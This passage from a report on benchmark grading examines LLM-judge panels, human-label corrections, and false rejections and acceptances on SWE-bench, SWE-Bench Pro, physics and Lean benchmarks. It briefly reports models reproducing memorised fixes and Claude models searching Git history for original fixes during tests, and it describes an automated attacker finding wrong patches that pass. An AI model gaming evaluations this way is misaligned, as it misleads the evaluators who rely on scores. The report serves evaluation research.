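effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

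The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, as the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies.

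Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct label is the one most of the 100 people chose. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. It was worth only 1.99 votes when the judges compared pairs of answers instead. Nobody has shown that the same figure holds for long reports or agents' work.

Panels still offer some protection when an evaluator lacks the human labels needed to pick the best single judge. They can also improve accuracy. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, combining Gemini with repeated grades from a smaller model raised the correlation with human grades above 0.8, compared with 0.77 for the better Gemini model alone. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that requiring every judge to agree lets fewer flawed proofs through than a majority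 vote does, but rejects more valid ones.

### Correcting a score with human labels

More judges can't reveal an error that they all share, but a sample of human verdicts can. The sample provides two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of valid work that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of deficient work that it rejects. They are 1 − n and 1 − f in the notation used earlier, so Rogan and Gladen's correction becomes

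true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% accepts 50% of a model's work, the estimated true rate is

(0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

If 43 of 100 attempts are valid, the judge accepts about 39 of them and about 11 of the 57 deficient ones, or about 50 in total.

The human sample limits how accurate the estimate can be. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge accepted 32 of the 44 agent attempts that a majority of three people had passed and 2 of the 56 that the majority had failed, which gives a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%. With only 44 valid attempts, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. If the judge then accepted 34% of a new batch, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 38% to 56% because of this uncertainty alone.

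The correction also fails when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. If the judge also accepts 50% of a second model's work, but that model's mistakes are persuasive enough to lower the judge's specificity to 60%, the second model's true rate is 20%, not 43%.

This happened in the WebArena results above, where the AI judge put Qwen2.5-VL 2.6 points ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put it nine points behind. Applying a single correction to both models could not have fixed the ranking, because as long as the judge is better than chance, the formula turns a higher observed score into a higher corrected score.

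A judge's error rate can also depend on whether a person or a model did the work. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert grader on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by AI. A judge validated on students' essays may need to be validated again before it grades a model's essays. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded became stronger. At 17% specificity, a judge's verdicts are better than chance only if its sensitivity is above 83%.

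The solution is to have people label a separate sample for each model, and a new one whenever a model changes substantially. This takes up some of the expert time that the AI judge was meant to save. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. AI judges therefore save the least expert time on the strongest models.

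The judge has to stay the same too. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher out of seven than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The newer model was closer to the human grades, so upgrading makes sense, but the evaluator then has to regrade earlier work.

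## How often graders reject valid work

Several groups have rechecked attempts marked as failures in benchmarks, and all of them found some valid work. The valid share of the rechecked failures ranges from about 4% in one audit to 60% in another. Much of that gap comes from which failures the auditors chose to review.

### A function name the task never mentions

Three engineers reviewed each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks before OpenAI released it in 2024, so its graders should rarely reject valid work. By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what OpenAI found when it investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

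The company reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that faults made 82 of the tasks (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests enforce details of one implementation. In 26 (18.8%), they check for functionality that the task description doesn't mention. The other seven have assorted problems.

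One of the 49 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. It includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the new code into a function called get_annotation. The task description does not mention that name, but the test file imports it:

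```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent might put the same logic in a function with a different name, or add it to an existing function. Python then cannot find get_annotation and stops with an error before running any test in the file. The agent would fail even if its diagrams were exactly what the user wanted.

The other common fault is testing for behavior that the task description leaves out, as in one SymPy task. A developer fixed three bugs in the function nthroot_mod with one set of edits, and the tests cover all three. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, that the function leaves zero out of its list of answers. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

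The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, since OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 could reliably solve. But the 59.4% rate among the reviewed tasks is certainly too high for the whole benchmark. Tests that reject most valid fixes will make o3 fail repeatedly, so selecting the tasks it keeps failing also selects for bad tests.

### Passing tests that should be nearly impossible

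Some models pass these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and its written reasoning suggests how. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is also in Django's release notes.

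OpenAI then checked three models for memorized answers. For every task, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, with GPT-5 adapting its approach. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username rules, including the line numbers.

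Narrow tests can reward memorization. A model that designs its own fix fails the pylint test, while one that has memorized get_annotation passes, so the score partly measures which models have seen the answer. The false-negative rate therefore differs between models, and a single correction can't be trusted for all of them. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

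OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, where the leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and formed their own views before seeing the automated analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

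These figures seem to conflict with a pass rate of 80.3%, since no model could score above 66% if a third of the tasks were impossible. This is partly because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken when their tests were too *easy*, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark still falls in the categories that make a task unfairly hard. If all of these were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best models must therefore have passed at least 5% of the benchmark, or some 36 tasks, despite overly strict tests or vague or misleading prompts.

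They could have done this in several ways. A strict test rejects a valid solution only if it differs from the reference in something the test checks. An agent may guess the expected name from the conventions of the surrounding code. Models may also remember some fixes, although OpenAI found less memorization here than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix word for word.

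An agent may also look for the answer during the test, since the original fix may still be in the software project's record of past changes, called the Git history. According to a conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes this way in 25% of the trials examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The talk did not establish how many of these attempts succeeded.

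Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, whereas both OpenAI audits began with tasks that already looked suspicious. Datacurve had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and an AI judge then decided which solutions were correct. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

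With a false-negative rate of 24%, a flawless system would score only 76%, less than the best models have scored. Thirty tasks may be too few for an accurate estimate. But if the estimate is right, the best models' solutions must match the tests' hidden details more often than those of the models Datacurve tried.

An AI judge that compares work with a reference solution can reject valid alternatives, as a strict test can. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) built coding benchmarks from past code changes at Meta. These had no tests suitable for grading, so GPT-5.5 compared each agent's patch with the one Meta had adopted. Engineers rated 58 of the model's verdicts and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong.

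All five wrong verdicts were rejections. In each case the description left out details that were in Meta's own patch, such as the priority of an item, and the judge penalized the agent for not supplying them. The sample is small, with 30 tasks and one engineer per task, but the cause is the same as in the pylint task, where the original developer made a choice that nobody passed on to the agent.

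### Rejected work on websites and desktops

Dong and colleagues took 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer. Two AI models labeled every attempt using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Then two groups of people, who couldn't see the models' labels, labeled 104 of the attempts, including all those the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks |
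|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

The 16 false negatives are 10.7% of the failures (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%), and the seven broken tasks are 4.7%. The reviewers could not settle another five cases. In one false negative, a WebArena task was to list the book recommendations among the top ten posts on a forum, and the benchmark's text matching rejected an answer that correctly listed all five. AssistantBench's tasks broke because they depend on the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) and search engines that no longer worked.

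WorkArena's grader made no errors in the 24 failures sampled, probably because it checks specific fields in specific records, so a correct answer can take few other forms. This is encouraging for graders that inspect records, but the sample is small. Even if one in ten failures were graded wrongly, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

The overall figure also depends on who labels the attempts. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. These attempts are harder than average because they include every case on which the two models disagreed. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false negatives instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10, so an audit based only on text logs can miss about 40% of the mistakes.

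### Physics answers in another form

In physics, graders have rejected correct answers on a much larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by physicists of questions from six benchmarks. In the three benchmarks that use material similar to public exercises and exams, the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on 152 questions. The model was actually wrong on four of them.

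Of the other 148 cases, 91 were false negatives and 57 were broken tasks, with a faulty question or reference answer. A typical false negative came from a PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal (multiply the top and bottom of the first by √6), but PHYBench's grader compares the form of the expressions and gave the model's answer no credit.

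The physicists discarded the faulty questions, and the researchers regraded the rest with an AI judge. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, averaged over four attempts per question.

| | PHYBench | PRISM-Physics | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions audited | 56 | 74 | 22 |
| Correct answer rejected | 40 | 48 | 3 |
| Faulty question or reference | 13 | 26 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 3 | 0 | 1 |
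| Original score, on 100 questions | 26.5% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Corrected score, on the remaining questions | 90.2% (87 questions) | 94.6% (74) | 92.1% (82) |
| Corrected score if every discarded question counted as wrong | 78.5% | 70.0% | 75.5% |

The original and corrected scores come from different sets of questions, so their difference does not measure the effect of better grading. The last row gives a lower limit on that effect by counting every discarded question as wrong. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics the score still rises by more than 50 points, so most of the improvement must come from the new grading. On UGPhysics it falls below the original score, so discarding questions could explain the whole increase. This limit is strict, because the model often solved the discarded questions correctly and was marked wrong only because of an error in the reference. However, the AI judge may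 have accepted some wrong answers, which would raise the corrected scores.

The other three benchmarks used original questions written by researchers, and the faults there were more often in the questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, the physicists attributed 86 of 98 apparent errors to the benchmark's material, eight to the model and four to the grader. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and excluded one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same AI judge, so the increase did not come from a better grader.

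### Why failures become less trustworthy as models improve

Grading errors have more influence on a benchmark's failures when the models are strong. Using the earlier notation, a system with true success rate *p* produces valid work that the grader rejects in a share pn of all attempts, and deficient work that it rejects in a share (1 − p)(1 − f). Together these are all the rejections, so

share of rejections that are wrong = pn / (pn + (1 − p)(1 − f))

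Take the grader from the earlier example, which rejects 10% of valid work and accepts 5% of deficient work. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| True success rate | Valid attempts rejected | Deficient attempts rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| 60% | 60 | 380 | 14% |
| 80% | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| 90% | 90 | 95 | 49% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but a larger share of its rejections are mistakes when the system is stronger, because more of the work it grades is valid. At a true success rate of 90%, a developer who studies the rejected work to find out what the model cannot do will spend half the time on valid work.

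*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), at the upper end of the table, gave agents 56 research tasks based on physicists' own projects. An agent passes only if its numbers match the reference values and an AI reviewer finds that its paper meets every essential criterion. GPT-6 Astra passed 25 of 168 attempts. The physicists who wrote the tasks then read its work, and a second group checked their conclusions. They found nine failed attempts that should have passed. Correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

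Nine of the 143 failures were grading mistakes. If all 25 passes were valid, there were 34 valid attempts, and the grader rejected 26% of them. The mistakes make up only 6% of the failures, which makes the grading look quite good, but that share is low mainly because the agent rarely succeeded.

CORE-Bench illustrates the lower end. Its agents receive the code and data from a scientific paper and have to reproduce particular results. In December 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told the benchmark's maintainers about grading errors he had noticed while testing Claude Opus 4.5. As *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts, the maintainers checked the model's answers by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dead web link. The score rose from 78% to 95%, which eliminated about three quarters of the remaining failures. (An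 earlier jump from 42% to 78% came from switching the software in which the model worked, so it had nothing to do with grading.)

Some of the errors came from a sensible attempt to allow for variation between runs. The maintainers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range they would expect from that variation. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. In other tasks, the agent used a correct method that the maintainers had not expected.

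When the benchmark was built, the best agents scored about 20%. At that score, the grader in the table would be wrong in fewer than three of every 100 rejections, so reading a few dozen failures would have revealed few errors. The maintainers concluded that automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark but the rest needed manual checks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now lists the benchmark as solved.

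The calculation assumes that the false-negative rate stays the same as models improve. The rate may rise because stronger agents find more methods that the authors did not foresee, as happened in CORE-Bench, or fall because they get better at guessing or remembering what the tests expect.

An audit of failures alone can't measure the false-negative rate, because that rate also depends on how many of the passes were valid. If five of GPT-6 Astra's 25 passes were actually deficient, the grader rejected nine of 29 valid attempts, or 31%, and the true pass rate was about 17% instead of 20%. Such an audit can only raise a score, because it finds valid work that failed but leaves undeserved passes in place. It can also distort a ranking if reviewers correct the leading model's wrongly failed attempts but not its rivals'.

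### Why METR found so few wrong rejections

METR found very few wrong rejections on SWE-bench Verified, the same benchmark where OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed. Maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 31 AI-written patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue, or 3.7%.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 kept failing, where bad tests are most common. METR's patches came from a pilot study and a later check. They were not a random sample either, but METR had not selected them because their tasks were unusually hard.

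The two figures also measure different things, since OpenAI counted tasks with faulty tests or descriptions, whereas METR counted issues on which a particular rejected patch was good. An agent can easily write a bad patch for a task with a faulty test, in which case rejecting the patch is correct. For example, the pylint test would reject a patch that drew the diagrams wrongly, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

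METR also set a higher standard for a valid patch. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject working code, while the maintainers in METR's study judged whether they would add the patch to their project. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes, even though their projects had adopted all of them.

Whether a rejected patch counts as valid can depend on the standard used, as a task in Lu, Pan and colleagues' *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) shows. The agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The screen output is identical, but the patch fails a required criterion because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. The patch is valid if judged by its behavior, but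 a maintainer might reasonably send it back.

A rough calculation suggests the two findings are compatible. Suppose 16.4% of the tasks are faulty and a model fails 40% of all tasks, including every faulty one. Faulty tasks then account for 41% of its failures. If half of its patches for those tasks work, about 20% of its failed patches are working code. If maintainers would accept 68% of that code, the same share as for the human fixes, they would accept about 14% of all its failed patches. With only 27 issues, METR's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

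The 14% is only an illustration, because the 50% in this calculation is a guess and models sometimes pass faulty tasks. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to whether a benchmark's remaining failures are meaningful. METR's is closer to what a project would gain by rereading the patches its tests reject.

### Which repairs work

Correcting the scoring program alone is the repair with the clearest results. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law, to particular cases. One scorer deleted decimal points before reading amounts, so it read the answer $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it, although the reference was $259,487. On the 96 cases of this type, correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with the same answers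 and references as before.

Evaluators can also correct a faulty reference and rescore the old answers. In another of the nine benchmarks, the program that computes the reference answers ignored an instruction on the tax form to enter zero if a certain result is negative. Adding this step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between two models.

If a task's instructions are wrong, evaluators have to rerun the models, because the old attempts followed the faulty instructions. After You and colleagues repaired their faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, GPT-6 Astra passed 19.6%, close to the 20.2% they had calculated by hand. This suggests that the reviewers had overturned the right failures.

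Another option is to tell the agent everything the tests require. An inspection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark, found that 10% lacked necessary information such as required names or exact wording. SWE-Bench Pro therefore adds lists of requirements and interfaces to its task descriptions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that this changes the task. An agent that is good at following a detailed specification may be worse at working out what a user's complaint implies, or the reverse. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also shows that the extra detail did not solve the problem.

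It is better to write tests that don't need the hidden detail. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests programs only through their documented interface, such as their commands or file formats, so agents can organize and name the internal code however they like. Agents also have access to the material that defines correct behavior, and the tests draw on it wherever possible. For example, a test may compare the program's output with the output of SQLite, a widely used database.

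To check each grader, Lu and colleagues have the task writer produce a second valid solution that differs from the reference. If the grader rejects it, the grader is too rigid. A second solution that didn't use the name get_annotation would have revealed this problem in the pylint test. The check covers only the variations that the task writer thinks of, and CORE-Bench's maintainers did not foresee the methods that their grader couldn't handle. For complex tasks, Lu and colleagues also use an AI model to adjust the tests to the names and wording that an agent has chosen. This should prevent many valid solutions from being rejected, but the model might also change a test so that a wrong solution passes.

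The best evidence that careful test writing helps comes from Datacurve's comparison of its own benchmark, DeepSWE, with SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks with handwritten graders that check observable behavior instead of a specific implementation. According to VentureBeat, these graders rejected correct solutions 1.1% of the time, compared with 24% for SWE-Bench Pro. An independent audit would be more convincing because Datacurve had an interest in the result, but the difference is very large.

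Loosening a grader may also let more bad work through. Dong and colleagues recommend testing each grader on both valid alternatives and wrong solutions. Lu and colleagues ask each task's author to imitate a lazy programmer and try to pass with an incomplete solution. Reducing one kind of error need not increase the other, since DeepSWE's graders also accepted fewer wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro's (0.3% compared with 8.5%).

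## How often graders accept work that falls short

Graders accept some work that is wrong. For example, a SymPy patch might hard-code the answer to the one example in the test. They also accept work that is correct as far as the tests go but that the people who asked for it would refuse, perhaps because nobody could maintain the code. More testing can expose wrong work, but someone usually has to read correct work to judge whether it is good enough.

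### What extra tests reveal

Suppose a task asks for a program that finds the second-largest number in a list. Its only test checks that [3, 1, 2] gives 2. A program that always returns the last item passes, but a new test with [4, 7, 9] exposes it. If the evaluator also adds [5, 5, 3] and expects 3, something less welcome happens:

| Program | [3, 1, 2] gives 2 | [4, 7, 9] gives 7 | [5, 5, 3] gives 3 |
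|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the last item | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sorts the list and takes the second from the top | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Removes repeats, then sorts and takes the second | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The task didn't specify whether a repeated number counts twice, so the program that sorts the list is a reasonable answer, but it still fails the test with two fives.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, used a language model and automatic variation of inputs to create about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' pass rates by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The new tests also revealed errors in 11% of the reference solutions.

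Extended tests are sometimes wrong too. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment with MBPP, a similar set of problems. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Many of the others had presumably failed tests like the one with two fives.

### Re-testing patches that passed

Bug fixes in large projects are harder to re-test than short functions. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches, written by three coding agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

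The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developer changed while fixing the bug, so a patch can break something covered by another file and still pass. The first check ran all the existing test files and exposed 68 faulty patches, or 7.8%, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the developer's. It traces which functions the patches affect, then prompts a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To discard tests whose results vary by chance, it runs each one 20 times with each patch. It found differences in 29.6% of the accepted patches.

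One of these patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the user's problem but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developer had repaired the check instead. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate.

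A patch that differs from the developer's isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch and the developer's patch both fixed the crash. With the agent's patch, however, the reloaded figure had lost its canvas, the object that draws it, while with the developer's patch it still had one. The bug report did not specify what should happen to the canvas.

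Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. By the same calculation, the share would be about 31% if all undecided patches were also wrong. The uncertainty comes mostly from vague bug reports, and inspecting more patches wouldn't remove it.

The 11% is the share of accepted patches that were deficient. The false-positive rate, the share of deficient patches that the tests accepted, was about 13% if every patch that failed the tests was deficient. SWE-Bench+, a 2024 re-examination of *SWE-bench*, looked at a weaker agent based on GPT-4 and judged 12.5% of its accepted fixes on the Verified tasks to be incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. Together, that is twice the share that Wang and colleagues found. But the agent had passed only 22.4% of the tasks, so the tests accepted only about 6% of its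 deficient work. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder for tests to catch, although the two studies also looked for mistakes in different ways.

Deliberate attempts to fool the tests succeed more often. Gupta and Joshi report a 2026 audit in which an automated attacker searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure how many tasks have weak tests, not how often an agent honestly trying to fix the bug will pass with a wrong patch. Newer benchmarks have weak tests too. For example, OpenAI found tests with low coverage in SWE-Bench Pro.

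### Patches that maintainers would send back

In a March 2026 study, METR measured the gap between passing a benchmark's tests and satisfying the people who maintain the code. Four active maintainers reviewed patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 of the original human patches. The AI patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

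METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated that rate as the best achievable and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points below the benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

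To find out whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor problems, METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way to acceptable. When METR applied this lower bar to both human and model patches, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their benchmark scores, so minor complaints can't explain most of the gap.

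METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke other code. The rest worked but were too wordy, ignored the project's conventions or had other quality problems. The 24.2 points therefore include both wrong patches that the tests missed and working patches that the maintainers rejected for quality. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and more that fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality, while GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

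The comparison with human patches puts the agents at a disadvantage, because a human developer usually revises a patch after reviewers comment on it, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The review conditions were also artificial, since the maintainers worked without the usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches.

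The models are now old, and we can't tell from the study whether the gap has closed since. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but this result depends on which models METR includes. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be widening or shrinking. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. The maintainers rejected nearly all of the failed patches they checked, so this probably made little difference.

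METR (2025) had already found, on larger tasks, a gap between passing tests and being ready to merge. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours, and the human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in METR's 2026 sample. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none of them ready to merge.

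Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests:

| Problem | Attempts that passed the tests (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 |
| Verbose, brittle or otherwise poor code | 2 |
| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 |

Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, all four would still fall short about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. But they estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish one of the four patches, about a third of the time the average task had taken, so an unacceptable patch could still save its user most of the work.

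### Twice the output and no more reversals

If so many AI patches fall short, we would expect companies that rely on them to undo a lot of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the company's code. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90% of them.

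The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature.

These results are compatible with METR's. METR graded first drafts, while the company's developers could correct a draft or discard it before merging. The developers also had newer models. A tool can double a team's output even if its drafts need half an hour of repair to pass a maintainer's review.

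Counting reverts also misses many problems. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and decides to remove the whole change, and adding another fix is often easier. The faulty SymPy check could go unnoticed for years, until someone entered an imaginary coordinate. Tangled code may slow down every later change without anyone reverting it. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that they cannot rule out more defects, service failures or code that is harder to maintain.

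Two of their other findings are reasons for caution. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A stable revert rate is less reassuring when fewer people are reading the code closely. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The company's data do not show whether these fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

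### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, because it can't tell whether the formal version means what the original problem meant. Here is a theorem that Lean accepts:

```
theorem always_zero (n : ℕ) : n - (n + 1) = 0
```

In ordinary arithmetic, 2 − 3 is −1. But Lean defines it as 0 in ℕ, the natural numbers, which include no negative numbers. Someone who writes ℕ in a problem about all the integers can change the problem's meaning without getting an error message.

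In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for this and similar faults in five Lean benchmarks. Their checking programs issued 4,833 warnings about roughly 10,000 problems. A machine-checked proof, such as a counterexample to the statement, confirmed the fault for 398 of the warnings. These numbers aren't error rates, because the 10,000 problems include several overlapping versions of the same benchmarks, and one statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the 398 proven faults also come from statements that one benchmark's files made Lean accept without proof.

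Mistranslating a math problem into formal language can make it easier or harder. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which its two sides are equal, but the formal version leaves out the second part, so a model can get full credit for proving only the inequality. Many statements in the ProofNet benchmark are weaker than the problems they translate, and models scored lower when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested them on a corrected version. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

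Occasionally the checking software is at fault. A bug in older versions of Lean let some proofs appear successful when the kernel had not checked them. At least three solutions claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, benefited from this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Translation errors are harder to eliminate because finding them requires comparing the meaning of two texts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using AI models for this on 92 problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the labeled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It could produce a list of possible errors, which an expert would still have to check.

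### Correct answers to unintended questions

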